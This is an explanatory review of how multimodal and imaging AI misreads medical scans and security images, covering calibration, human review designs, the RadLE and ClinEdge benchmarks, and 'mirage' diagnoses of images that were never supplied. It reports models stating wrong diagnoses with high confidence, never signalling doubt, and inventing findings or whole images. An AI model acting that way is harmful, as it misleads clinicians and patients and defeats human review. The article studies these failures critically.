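# Multimodal AI in high-stakes decisions: misdiagnosis, confident error and the evidence on human review

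## How image-reading AI goes wrong and why confident errors get through

Multimodal AI models take images, audio or video as well as text, and usually answer in text. The best known are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, which anyone can ask what an X-ray or a photograph of a rash shows. Hospitals and police forces also use narrow imaging AI, which is software trained for one image task, such as marking suspicious areas on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), spotting guns in security footage or matching a face against a database. Both kinds of system misread some images. Where a misreading could injure a patient or lead to an innocent person being detained, the usual safeguard is human review, in which a person can confirm, change or reject the output before anyone acts on it.

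A reviewer with many images to check needs a reason to look closely at any one of them. A confident error, meaning a wrong output with a high confidence score or no sign of uncertainty, doesn't provide that reason as a visibly uncertain answer would.

### From image to text

Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, an introductory book on these models, divides their work into encoding, reasoning and decoding. The software cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. A network called the visual encoder then adjusts each list using the others, so that the numbers for a patch of lung also include information about the ribs around it. A connecting layer converts these adjusted lists, called visual tokens, into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model processes them together with the user's question and produces the answer one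 token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

The encoder in Google's open model Gemma 3 divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches until 256 visual tokens remain, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). Each token represents a square 56 pixels across. A hairline fracture may be only a few pixels wide, and if the averaging removes it, the language model never receives it.

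At the decoding step the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, given what has come before:

P(answer) = P(word 1 | image, question) × P(word 2 | image, question, word 1) × …

Both the image and the wording of the question influence these probabilities. If the question mentions a disease, sentences about that disease become more likely, whatever the image shows. In *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, Cao and Peng (2026) added false clinical claims to questions about medical images and tested ten models on those questions. Most of the models were small or a few years old. Their average accuracy was 15.8% on the questions with false claims and 51.3% on plain questions.

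*Agentic AI and Large Language Models in Radiology* points out that an error can begin when the software analyses the image or when it writes the text. The finished sentence looks the same either way. Fluent text is also a poor guide to how well a model handles the picture. On *MarrBench* (2026), which sets AI agents classic vision tasks such as tracing the glands in a tissue sample or marking the faults on a circuit board, the best system, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 65.2 out of 100 overall and 40.8 on the tasks that used real images.

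Narrow imaging AI does not write text. It outputs a label, a box around part of the image or a score, and its designers fix the possible outputs in advance. A mammogram tool can mark healthy tissue or miss a tumour, but unlike a multimodal model, it cannot describe a metal implant that the patient never had. Medical multimodal models fall between the two. Mehmood, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, class them as "domain" models, which are trained broadly, but on biomedical images and text. These models still write free text, and the paper lists plausible statements about findings that are not there among the main obstacles to clinical use.

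### Kinds of misreading and the harm they do

A missed finding, or false negative, is an abnormality that appears in the image but not in the AI's output. The typical harm is delayed treatment, and its severity varies widely. In *CRIMSON*, a method for scoring AI-written chest X-ray reports, Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026) worked with chest radiologists to weight each finding by its consequences. A tension pneumothorax (trapped air that compresses the lung and heart) gets a weight of 1, the maximum. A finding that changes a patient's care but isn't urgent gets 0.5. Calcium in the aorta of a 75-year-old gets zero because it is normal at that age, though the same calcium in a 25-year-old might call for action.

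Some missed findings are hard to notice because the rest of the AI's answer is correct. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven AI systems 32 real cases that doctors had picked for their difficulty. One X-ray showed a broken thighbone and a broken kneecap. Only two systems identified both fractures. Another reported the thighbone but left out the kneecap, and a reader who sees one fracture correctly described has little reason to suspect a second.

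An invented finding, or false positive, is a report of something that is not there. In medicine, it leads to needless tests, drugs or surgery. Sharma and colleagues found that systems reading one X-ray taken after an operation described a fracture and a repair that had never existed, and missed the hardware that was in the patient. A false positive from a gun detector or a face-matching system leads to a needless armed police response or a wrongful detention.

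Current models readily invent findings that something else in the case suggests. In *Trick-or-Treat*, Banerjee, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired 40 real chest X-rays with computer-generated photographs of patients. Half of the photographs showed a sign of the disease that the X-ray suggested. The other half showed a lookalike, such as acne instead of chickenpox, or purple nail polish instead of nails turned blue by lack of oxygen. Given only the lookalike photographs, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1 wrongly reported a significant abnormality in 25% to 37.5% of cases. Adding the X-ray raised that range to 45% to 57.5%. When the photograph showed a real sign, all three models missed it less often with the X-ray. The test is adversarial by design, so its rates do not carry over to an ordinary clinic. It does show how an invented finding comes to fit the rest of the case, which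 is what a busy reader checks for.

In one of these pairs, GPT-6 Astra correctly described a port-wine stain, a harmless birthmark, from the photograph alone, but called it bruising when the photograph was shown with an X-ray that suggested injury. Banerjee and colleagues count this as an invented finding, but it resembles another kind of error, in which the model identifies the right feature and misinterprets it. Baharoon and colleagues divide such errors into over-interpretation and under-interpretation, and also score errors in severity, measurement and certainty. Errors like these can lead to excessive or delayed treatment. Five of the seven systems that Sharma and colleagues tested chose too extensive an operation for a patient with a pelvic injury, and calling a large collection of fluid "small" could delay urgent treatment.

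Finally, the output can name the wrong body part or the wrong side. Naming the wrong body part is rare. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* (von der Stück, Vuskov and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems from early 2025 and found that only 4.6% of answers mistook the body region or the type of scan, while 74.4% contained an invented finding. A wrong body part is also fairly easy to spot, because a doctor looking at a knee will notice a report about a shoulder. Writing left for right is harder to notice, because the sentence reads equally well both ways, and the mistake can send a needle or a scalpel to the healthy side. Baharoon and colleagues treat the wrong lung as a significant error and a slightly wrong position within the same lobe as negligible.

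The number of errors in a radiology report is a poor measure of harm, because some errors are clinically insignificant. For *RadMatch* (2026), researchers planted errors in radiology reports, intending all of them to be clinically significant, and had radiologists grade them. The radiologists judged 71% of the invented findings insignificant, because an added finding is often benign.

### Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value

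Three ratios describe how often a yes-or-no system is right.

- Sensitivity is the share of ill people whom the system flags: true positives ÷ (true positives + false negatives).
- Specificity is the share of healthy people whom it clears: true negatives ÷ (true negatives + false positives).
- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are ill: true positives ÷ (true positives + false positives).

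Sensitivity and specificity describe the system. Positive predictive value also depends on how common the illness is, and this catches many people out. Take 1,000 people of whom 10 are ill, and a system with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% each:

| | Ill (10) | Healthy (990) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags | 9 | 99 | 108 |
| System clears | 1 | 891 | 892 |

Only 9 of the 108 alarms are true, a positive predictive value of 8.3%, so eleven in twelve alarms are false even though the system is 90% accurate. Software that cleared everybody would be 99% accurate, because only 10 of the 1,000 people are ill, but it would miss all 10. If 100 of the 1,000 people were ill, the same system would produce 90 true alarms and 90 false ones, and the positive predictive value would be 50%.

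When a system searches for something rare, such as cancer in women without symptoms or a gun in a school corridor, most of the alarms that reach the reviewer are false. The reviewer mostly dismisses alarms but must still catch the one in twelve that is real. If people check only the alarms, no reviewer sees the cases the system wrongly cleared.

### Confidence and calibration

Many systems attach a confidence score to their output. The score is useful only if it means what it appears to mean, and calibration is the measure of that: of all the answers that a well-calibrated system gives at 80% confidence, 80% are right. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

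ECE = Σ (nᵦ ÷ N) × |accuracyᵦ − confidenceᵦ|

Here N is the number of answers, nᵦ is the number in bin b, and the sum runs over all the bins. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 60 of them at 95% confidence and 40 at 75%, and is right 70% of the time in both groups. The error is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.17, an average gap of 17 percentage points. The model is overconfident in both groups, which is also the common pattern in practice. In *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, Byun, Corbeil and colleagues (2026) found that average confidence on questions about medical images was 19 to 34 points above accuracy for each of eight open models.

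A low expected calibration error (ECE) can mislead, however. A model that is right 70% of the time and gives every answer a confidence score of 70% has an ECE of zero, but its scores don't help reviewers find the wrong answers. For the scores to help, wrong answers must get lower scores than right ones. Researchers call this property discrimination, and it matters more than calibration for human review.

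Systems also differ in where their confidence score comes from. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, note that a conventional image classifier gives a probability for each possible label, whereas a chatbot gives only text. There are three common ways to get a score from a chatbot. A developer with access to the model's internals can read the probabilities of the answer words. A user can ask for a percentage, which the model generates like any other text. A user can also ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. These methods give different results. For Gemini 3 Pro, a model from late 2025, Han and colleagues found that the percentage in its first answer distinguished right answers from wrong ones little better than chance, while agreement across 20 repeats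 did clearly better.

Most users see a model's wording but no probability, and confident wording doesn't mean the probability was high. A model might give "fracture" a probability of 55% and then write "There is a fracture of the left hip." A radiologist with the same doubts would probably write "possible fracture" and suggest another view. In the cases that Sharma and colleagues used, no system expressed doubt, asked for better images or abstained (declined to answer because of uncertainty) on any case it failed.

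### Why confident errors escape

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 scans and misreads 100 of them. The reviewer has time to study only 100 scans closely, so the AI marks the 100 it is least certain about, and the reviewer accepts its readings of the other 900. Assume the reviewer catches every error in the scans studied closely.

Suppose two AIs each read 1,000 scans, misread 100 and mark 100 as uncertain, and a reviewer checks only the marked scans and catches every error in them. The first AI marks 70 of its misread scans, so 30 errors reach patients, while the second marks only 10, so 90 do. Both AIs are 90% accurate and take the same amount of the reviewer's time, but three times as many errors reach patients from the second because it gave most of its wrong readings with confidence. Its uncertainty marks are worthless, because a reviewer who picked 100 scans at random would also expect to find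 10 errors.

Improving the reviewer helps only a little, especially with the second AI. If a reviewer who studies a case closely catches only 80% of errors, 44 errors get through from the first AI and 92 from the second. A perfect reviewer would spare 14 more patients an error with the first AI and 2 more with the second.

Correcting the scores afterwards is not enough either. The standard corrections use answers already known to be right or wrong to bring the confidence scores into line with accuracy, and they can do this well. With one such method, Byun and colleagues cut the calibration error of stated confidence on open-ended questions from 0.419 to 0.042, averaged over mid-sized models. But the correction keeps the scores in the same order, so the same 100 scans stay at the bottom of the list and the same errors are missed. If the hospital instead sends the reviewer every scan below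 a fixed score, more scans will fall below it once the scores are lowered, so the reviewer will see more of the errors but have more scans to read. To change the order, developers have to add new information or retrain the model. In *Just how sure are you?*, Carman (2026) retrained two small models and improved the separation of right from wrong answers by at least 26%, along with their calibration.

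The example assumes that a reviewer who looks closely makes up their own mind, which is optimistic. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence that one could have weighed oneself, and researchers measure it by deliberately giving people wrong advice. A high confidence score plausibly makes it worse. Byun and colleagues give the example of a wrong diagnosis at 90% confidence, which may lead a doctor to skip a laboratory test or delay the right treatment. Reviewers can also be too sure of themselves. *80% Confidence, Only 37% Success* (Gueta, 2026), an article on the news site ynet, reports an Israeli study in which professionals diagnosed difficult X-rays correctly about 37% of the time while remaining very confident. On such images, reviewers can't rely much on either the machine's confidence or their own to warn them of an error.

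### Forms of human review

Human review can take several forms, which differ in how much the reviewer knows about the AI's answer before forming a view.

When AI serves as a second reader, either a person interprets the image before the AI's reading is introduced, or the AI replaces one of two people who would each have read the scan alone. The AI cannot sway a judgment the person has already recorded, and a disagreement between the two is a warning even when both are confident. An error gets through when both readers make it, or when whoever settles the disagreement sides with the wrong one. If each reader independently missed 10% of cancers, together they would miss only 1%. The real figure is higher because a faint tumour is hard for both to see. A second AI is an even weaker check on the first. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases in the study by Sharma and colleagues, most of the seven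 systems picked the same wrong option.

AI advice can appear while a person is reading an image, as marks on the image or a score beside it. This saves time and can draw attention to small details. It also creates a risk of automation bias, because the person sees the suggestion before reaching a conclusion. They may pay less attention to an unmarked region than they would have without the software.

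In sign-off, the AI produces a complete output and a person approves or corrects it, as when a radiologist edits an AI-drafted report or a security officer confirms an alert. The person may check the text but neglect the image. *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance* lists the errors that can be found from a report's wording alone, such as a finding that changes sides between two paragraphs. The list doesn't include findings that the report never mentions, because the wording alone can't reveal them. Reviewers may also face an unfamiliar mix of errors. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), radiologists compared original chest X-ray reports with AI-written ones and found errors in both, so human reports are not an error-free standard. Disease accounted for 67.2% of the errors in the AI-written reports and 58.4% of those in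 the originals, where a larger share concerned the position of tubes and lines.

Deferral sends only selected cases to a person, usually the uncertain ones, and accepts the AI's output for the rest. It saves the most labour of any arrangement, but it also depends the most on the AI's uncertainty marks. Nobody reviews a confident error under deferral, whereas a second reader or a careful person at sign-off might notice it.

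## Hard radiology cases: what leading models get wrong and how sure they are

Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE) is a set of difficult diagnostic cases from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. The first version, released in September 2025, measured how often AI models named the right disease. Version 2.0, released by July 2026, also has models rate their confidence and lets them decline to answer.

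Version 1 of *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) compared five AI models with four board-certified radiologists and four trainees on 50 cases. Two experienced radiologists picked these from cases collected from radiologists and trainees at several institutions. Each case was a single image with no patient history and had one diagnosis that a specialist could reach from it. The images were 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 X-rays. The doctors and models named one diagnosis per case, earning a full point for an exact answer and half a point for a partly correct one.

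The radiologists scored 83%. GPT-5 did best among the models with 30%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (29%), OpenAI's o3 (23%), Grok-4 (12%) and Claude Opus 4.1 (1%). When the researchers ran GPT-5 through its developer interface, raising the reasoning effort from lowest to highest improved its score only from 25% to 26%, while the average time per case rose from about 10 seconds to 66.

Those models and their scores are now out of date. Two months later, the lab gave the same 50 cases to Google's new Gemini 3 Pro, as Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. The model scored 51% in a single run on Google's website and averaged 57% over three runs through the developer interface. It correctly diagnosed acute appendicitis on a scan where GPT-5 had wavered between two other bowel diseases and never reliably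 located the appendix.

The claim in the title depends on the trainees' score of 45%, which is doubtful. The original paper reports that trainees scored 45% overall but 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on X-rays, and an average can't be lower than all of its parts. Weighting the three figures by the number of cases gives about 56%. If that is the true score, Gemini 3 Pro's 51% was below the trainees and its 57% was level with them. The models' figures are consistent, so this doubt doesn't affect their rise from 30% to over 50%.

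### Where the errors arise

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Datta and colleagues read this text and sorted the mistakes into three main categories, with examples from GPT-5.

Perceptual errors are mistakes in what the model reports in the image. One case showed a ureterocele, in which the lower end of the tube from the kidney balloons into the bladder. GPT-5 did not mention the ballooning (under-detection). It also described many cysts in normal kidneys (over-detection), which led it to diagnose polycystic kidney disease. In another case, it found a cyst in the middle of the chest but did not place it inside the right atrium of the heart, an error the paper calls mislocalisation.

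In an interpretive error, the model describes a real feature but draws the wrong conclusion. GPT-5 noted a raised collarbone in a patient whose collarbone had separated from the shoulder blade, but diagnosed a dislocation of the shoulder joint itself. Interpretive errors also include premature closure, or settling on a diagnosis before considering the alternatives. In a case of Joubert syndrome, an inherited brain malformation, GPT-5 noted a change in the brainstem, named a different disease that affects the same area and wrote "no further explanations needed".

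Communication errors are contradictions between the model's reasoning and its answer. On one chest X-ray, GPT-5 listed a narrow heart and flattened diaphragms, which are signs of over-inflated lungs, and then called the image normal. This is the only category of error a reviewer could catch without looking at the scan, provided the reasoning is displayed and the reviewer reads it.

The paper also describes four patterns that it compares to human cognitive biases. For example, models tended to diagnose rare chest conditions as pneumonia or a blood clot in the lung, perhaps because public image collections contain so many cases of those. In another case, GPT-5's reasoning identified two abnormal fusions between bones in a foot, but its answer named only one. This may be due more to the test than to the model, since the prompt demanded a single diagnosis.

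A model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached its answer, and Datta and colleagues describe these patterns as tendencies, not established mechanisms. They do think that perception is the main weakness, especially under-detection. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports supporting evidence from a separate study of chest imaging, published in *Radiology* in August 2026, in which text descriptions written by experts raised model accuracy from 27% to 76%. A lack of medical knowledge therefore can't have been the only obstacle. Some of the gain may have come from the experts' judgment, though, because an expert who describes a scan has already decided which features matter.

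### Version 2.0 and the option to say "I don't know"

Version 1 can't show how sure the models were because its prompt forbade them to express uncertainty. Version 2.0 was built to measure their confidence. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, it has 200 cases, on which the lab tested 16 models and compared their results with those of a panel of radiologists. Each answer comes with a confidence rating from 0 to 4. A right answer at high confidence earns full points, a wrong one at high confidence loses the same number, and "I don't know" scores zero.

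The radiologists scored 988.7 points out of a possible 2,000, and the best model scored 758. These totals are not accuracy rates, since wrong answers subtract points. On plain accuracy the strongest models had nearly caught up with the radiologists. The lab publishes three rankings, and a different model led each of them:

| Ranking | What it measures | Leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence-weighted score | Right and wrong answers, weighted by stated confidence | Claude Fable 5 |
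| Accuracy | Share of the 200 cases diagnosed correctly | Gemini 3 Pro |
| Handover | Reliability of the answers given alone, how many cases those cover, and whether uncertain cases go to a specialist | Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) |

Several leading commercial models gave many wrong diagnoses at high confidence. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and models trained specifically for medicine did worse. They attempted nearly every case and were often wrong, usually with medium or high confidence. The lab said several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often.

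Medical training doesn't necessarily make a model worse at radiology. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a radiology model from the company harrison.ai and tests it on RadBench, the company's own set of 105 X-ray cases with 497 questions. According to the report, the model had the highest accuracy of all the systems compared on closed questions, such as yes-or-no and multiple choice, and was the only one to reach the pass mark in a simulation of the FRCR, the British specialist examination for radiologists. These results deserve some suspicion because the vendor was testing its own product, and passing an exam doesn't show that a model declines to answer when it should. The medical models in RadLE 2.0 had low accuracy and also failed to abstain, which is a separate fault.

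The top models in the table are older than GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Fable 5.1, the models that invented findings in the experiment with lookalike photographs. The lab plans to add new models as they appear. Accuracy changed so much between September and November 2025 that the 758 points are best read as a mid-2026 figure.

### What the scoring rule rewards

With 2,000 points for 200 cases, a right answer at full confidence should be worth 10 points, and a wrong one should cost 10. The Decoder does not list the points for lower confidence ratings. Suppose that the rule is symmetric at every level, so that an answer with a stake of s points gains s if it is right and loses s if it is wrong. If p is the probability that the answer is right, the expected score is:

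p × s − (1 − p) × s = s(2p − 1)

This is positive only when p is greater than one half. At full stake, an answer with an 80% chance of being right gains 6 points on average, and one with a 30% chance loses 4.

The confidence-weighted score therefore penalises guessing. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of being right on each of 100 cases and a 30% chance on each of the other 100. If it answers all 200 at full confidence, it gets about 110 right and scores about 200 points. If it declines the harder 100, it gets only about 80 right but scores about 600. Guessing would still raise its accuracy ranking, which may be why Gemini 3 Pro could lead on accuracy without leading on the confidence-weighted score.

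Because s multiplies the whole formula, the best stake is always the largest one when p is above one half, and zero when p is below it. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, full confidence scores 4 points on average, while a more honest middle rating with a stake of 5 scores 2. A symmetric rule therefore rewards a good decision about whether to answer, but not accurate confidence. Statisticians call a scoring rule "proper" if honest reporting gives the best expected score, and this one is not proper.

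Fixing this requires a penalty that rises faster than the reward as confidence increases. Suppose an answer given with middling confidence gains or loses 6 points, while a full-confidence answer gains 10 or loses 30. With a 70% chance of being right, the middling rating now earns 2.4 points on average and full confidence loses 2. Full confidence becomes the better choice only when the chance of being right is above about 86%. If the lab's unlisted points for the lower ratings follow a pattern like this, the criticism no longer applies.

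The threshold of one half is also low for medicine. If a wrong diagnosis does k times as much harm as a right one does good, answering is worthwhile only when p, the probability of being right, is greater than k ÷ (k + 1). A symmetric rule sets k at 1, which gives the threshold of one half. If a wrong diagnosis is nine times as bad as a right one is good, the model should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right.

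The ranking is still informative, because a model that gives its right answers high ratings and its wrong ones low ratings will beat a model that assigns the same ratings at random. But a single total doesn't show how many confident errors a model made. A model that answers all 200 cases at full confidence and gets 138 right scores 760 points, with 62 confident errors. A model that answers only 76 cases, gets every one right and declines the rest also scores 760, with no confident errors. A hospital would want to know which model it was buying, so the handover ranking is arguably more useful to it than the main one. Using confidence to decide which cases go to a person raises further problems, which are discussed later with the evidence on deferral.

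### ClinEdge and the second fracture

Each RadLE case requires a diagnosis from one image. The 32 cases in ClinEdge, released in October 2026, are closer to a consultation because most pair a real patient's scans with a short history, and many include a question about what to do next. Sharma and colleagues put each case to seven systems through their public websites or apps, for 224 graded answers. Only 47 (21%) passed. Each system passed between 5 and 8 cases, too narrow a range to rank them, and all seven failed the same 11 cases. Four of the 224 runs never finished for technical reasons, but leaving them out hardly changes the pass rate.

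The team has only three members: Anurag Sharma, an orthopaedic surgeon; Aditya Sharma, an AI engineer at FutrBridge; and Sapna Baalwan, an independent researcher. They have published four cases in full and may charge AI developers for evaluation on the other 28, which gives them a commercial interest. No vendor paid for the work. Anurag Sharma chose the cases, wrote the questions and graded every answer. A panel of 19 physicians, many of them from one medical college in Jaipur, then checked the grades against the saved conversations. No doctors took the test, so there is no human score to compare with the 21%.

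The systems' answers often stop at the first abnormality, which is the finding with the most bearing on human review. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed a hidden second fracture, so every treatment plan was based on an incomplete account of the injury. The paper suggests that current training rewards a model for finding an abnormality rather than for accounting for the whole image. It proposes a new measure, secondary-finding recall, which is the share of all expert-identified findings in an image that a system also reports.

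The explanation is plausible but unproven. When an answer leaves out a fracture, readers can't tell whether the model missed it or detected it and then dropped it, as GPT-5 did with the fused bones in the foot. Radiologists also tend to search less carefully after finding one abnormality, and without a human comparison it is unclear whether the models are more prone to this.

A correct final answer could also hide a misreading. In one case, the team deliberately wrote a patient history that conflicted with the X-ray. All seven systems chose the right option from the list, but the graders failed three because they had misread the X-ray.

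Results also depended on the question format. Six scenarios appeared both as multiple-choice and as open questions, and in 16 of the 42 paired results a system passed one form and failed the other. For the patient with the broken thighbone and kneecap, four systems chose the right option from a list, but only two found both fractures without one. The options may have served as a hint, and people don't provide such a list when they upload a scan.

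The systems' agreement on wrong multiple-choice options, mentioned earlier as a reason not to rely on a second AI, should count for less because several of the wrong options were answers the systems had given to the open questions. Their shared misses on open questions, such as the hip fracture, are better evidence that their errors overlap.

Claude Fable 5 did well in RadLE 2.0, but it was also one of the seven systems tested in ClinEdge, none of which expressed doubt about a case it failed. The cases and settings differ, so the results are only loosely comparable. The RadLE 2.0 prompt asked for a confidence rating and allowed "I don't know" as an answer, while ClinEdge only presented the case, as a patient or a junior doctor would. A model that can report uncertainty when asked may not do so unprompted.

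### Do hard cases understate everyday performance?

Both benchmarks use cases chosen for their difficulty, so their error rates, such as a model's 79% on ClinEdge, do not show how often models would fail with patients in general. Datta et al. and Sharma et al. both acknowledge this. Even the radiologists got about one in six of the RadLE cases wrong, which would be alarming in routine work.

Models have also done far better on other tests. Datta and colleagues cite an evaluation in which OpenAI's o1 scored 59% on a radiology society's "Case of the Day" questions, statistically level with expert radiologists. OpenAI's o3, which scored 23% on RadLE, scored 72% on questions from the Japanese radiology board exam, according to AuntMinnie's *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*. However, it scored 67% on the same questions with the images removed. It could answer most of them from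 the text alone, so the exam is a poor measure of how well it reads scans.

Some users think the difficulty has largely gone. A June 2026 blog post, *a plea to the llm labs let the models diagnose*, describes a smartphone photograph of a blood smear from which GPT-5.2 had consistently diagnosed the wrong type of leukaemia. By June, every leading model that would answer gave a reasonable list of three possible diagnoses, and the author was struggling to find cases they couldn't solve. That fits the rapid rise in RadLE accuracy, but listing three reasonable candidates is much easier than giving one specific diagnosis, and one person's puzzle cases are thin evidence.

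The objection also assumes that ordinary clinical cases are easier for a model than selected ones, which isn't always true. Wu and colleagues (2026) tested models on two collections, RadEdu and RealClin, whose names suggest teaching material and real clinical cases. The commercial models did worse on RealClin, with o3 falling from 1.14 to 0.79 on the study's scale, although some open models improved. When the researchers supplied full scans at ten frames a second, all eight models that could process them scored between 5% and 31% lower than they had with single images. RadLE makes the task easier than ordinary practice by supplying a single image from the right slice, but often harder by withholding the patient's history.

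For human review, whether a model's confidence falls on hard cases matters more than its error rate on them. If 50 of a hospital's 1,000 scans are difficult, and a model misreads half of those and 3% of the rest, it is right about 95% of the time overall, but 25 of its roughly 54 errors are in the difficult scans. A radiologist could find nearly half the errors by rereading those 50 scans, but only if the model had marked them as uncertain.

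## Diagnoses that do not come from the image

Hospital software sometimes fails to attach a scan, and patients sometimes forget to upload one. A model that receives only the question should ask for the missing image. Researchers at Stanford University found that leading models often described an image anyway, and they called such a description a mirage. Unlike an invented finding, which adds a false detail to a real image, a mirage describes an image that the model made up entirely.

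### Questions without images

For *Mirage* (2026), Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images and sent them to models with no image attached. The set, called Phantom-0, has ten questions in each of 20 categories, including chest X-rays, skin conditions, licence plates and satellite views. One question is what type of fracture is visible in "this chest X-ray". GPT-5 then classified each response by whether it mentioned the missing image or expressed any uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

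The models included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all from 2025, and their mirage rates averaged over 60%. When the researchers added a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models produced mirages 90% to 100% of the time. Mirages were less common in the companies' consumer apps than through their developer interfaces, but adding a line to the prompt saying there was one attachment raised the apps' rates to similar levels.

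When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 named kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 named heart muscle, and each listed the structures a textbook would mention. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a large stroke on the left side of a brain scan that did not exist.

Asadi and colleagues tested which diseases Gemini 3 Pro invents by asking it to diagnose five kinds of image, 200 times each, without supplying any images. "Normal" and refusals to diagnose were among the most common single results, but diseases together outnumbered them. The model often named conditions that need urgent attention, including melanoma and STEMI, a type of heart attack. If an image fails to upload, the model could therefore send a healthy person to an emergency department.

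### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues also removed the images from established benchmarks. They define the mirage score as the share of a model's accuracy that remains:

mirage score = accuracy without images ÷ accuracy with images × 100%

MicroVQA has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 61.5% of them correctly with the images and 43.8% (456 questions) without them. Its mirage score, the share of its accuracy that it kept without the images, is 43.8 ÷ 61.5, or 71%. Across six benchmarks, the four models tested kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average without the images, and mirage scores were highest on medical benchmarks.

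The mirage score does not correct for lucky guesses. MicroVQA questions have five options, so random guessing would get 20% right. A model that scored 61.5% with images would therefore have a mirage score of 33% even if it got no useful information from the text. Subtracting 20 points from GPT-5.1's accuracy both with and without images lowers its mirage score from 71% to 57%. The distortion is larger on yes-or-no questions, where a model that is 75% accurate with images could reach a mirage score of 67% by guessing at random.

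The paper also states that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy with text alone was greater than the gain from adding images. Its own counts contradict this for Gemini 3 Pro on two benchmarks. On one of them, MicroVQA, the model scored 32% without images and 69% with them, a gain of 37 points. The broader finding that models keep much of their accuracy without images still holds.

Asadi and colleagues took a small language model that cannot process images and trained it on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. The model had 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). On questions held back from training, it beat all the leading multimodal models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Because the model was trained on questions from the same benchmark, the scores are not a fair comparison of medical skill.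 They show that many of the answers can be inferred from the wording of the questions and options.

Benchmark designers often look for questions that a model can answer without the image by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. When Asadi and colleagues did this with GPT-5.1, its accuracy on all three benchmarks tested was lower than when they left out the image but asked the questions as if it were there. The usual check therefore misses some questions that a model can answer without the image. The researchers suggest that models have a cautious mode for guessing and another for imagined images, but they did not examine the models' internal workings. Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, perhaps because some of the questions were in its training data.

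*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from Microsoft, found some of the clues in the answer options. The researchers selected 175 five-option questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66% with images and 38% without. When the researchers replaced all the wrong options with options from unrelated questions, its score without images fell to 20%, the level of random guessing, so the original wrong options had evidently helped it guess. GPT-4o, an older model, scored only 3.4% without images, far below the models that guessed, because it usually refused to answer, which is the right response in a clinic.

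### What B-Clean removes

B-Clean is the Stanford team's method for making benchmarks depend more on images. The researchers run every model they want to compare without images and delete each question that any of them answers correctly. They then compare the models, with images, on the questions that remain. Cleaning three benchmarks in this way removed about three quarters of the questions and lowered almost every score:

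| Benchmark | Questions kept | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The lower scores don't measure the models' true visual ability. On the cleaned MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 did worse than random guessing, which can happen because the cleaning method deletes questions whose text points to the right answer and keeps those whose text points to a wrong one.

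B-Clean also deletes questions that a model answered correctly by luck. If three models each guessed at random among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so the method would delete about half of a benchmark that contained no clues. Asadi and colleagues recommend using the cleaned scores only to compare the models used in the cleaning. The ranking of those models changed on two of the three benchmarks after cleaning.

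### The Carnegie Mellon study

A later experiment found far fewer mirages. For *Hearsay*, Vohra (2026) sent 11,700 requests to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each asking for a diagnosis from a chest X-ray, a brain MRI or an image of a mole, with no image attached. Most requests also gave the patient's age, sex and race. The models invented a diagnosis in 18% of responses and declined in the rest, according to the university's summary, *CMU Study Shows LLMs May Invent Information When Missing Key Data* (Sapio, 2026).

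The 18% is an average of very different rates across models. The paper's breakdown implies that GPT-5.4 invented a diagnosis in about half of its responses, Claude in about 4% and Gemini in less than 1%.

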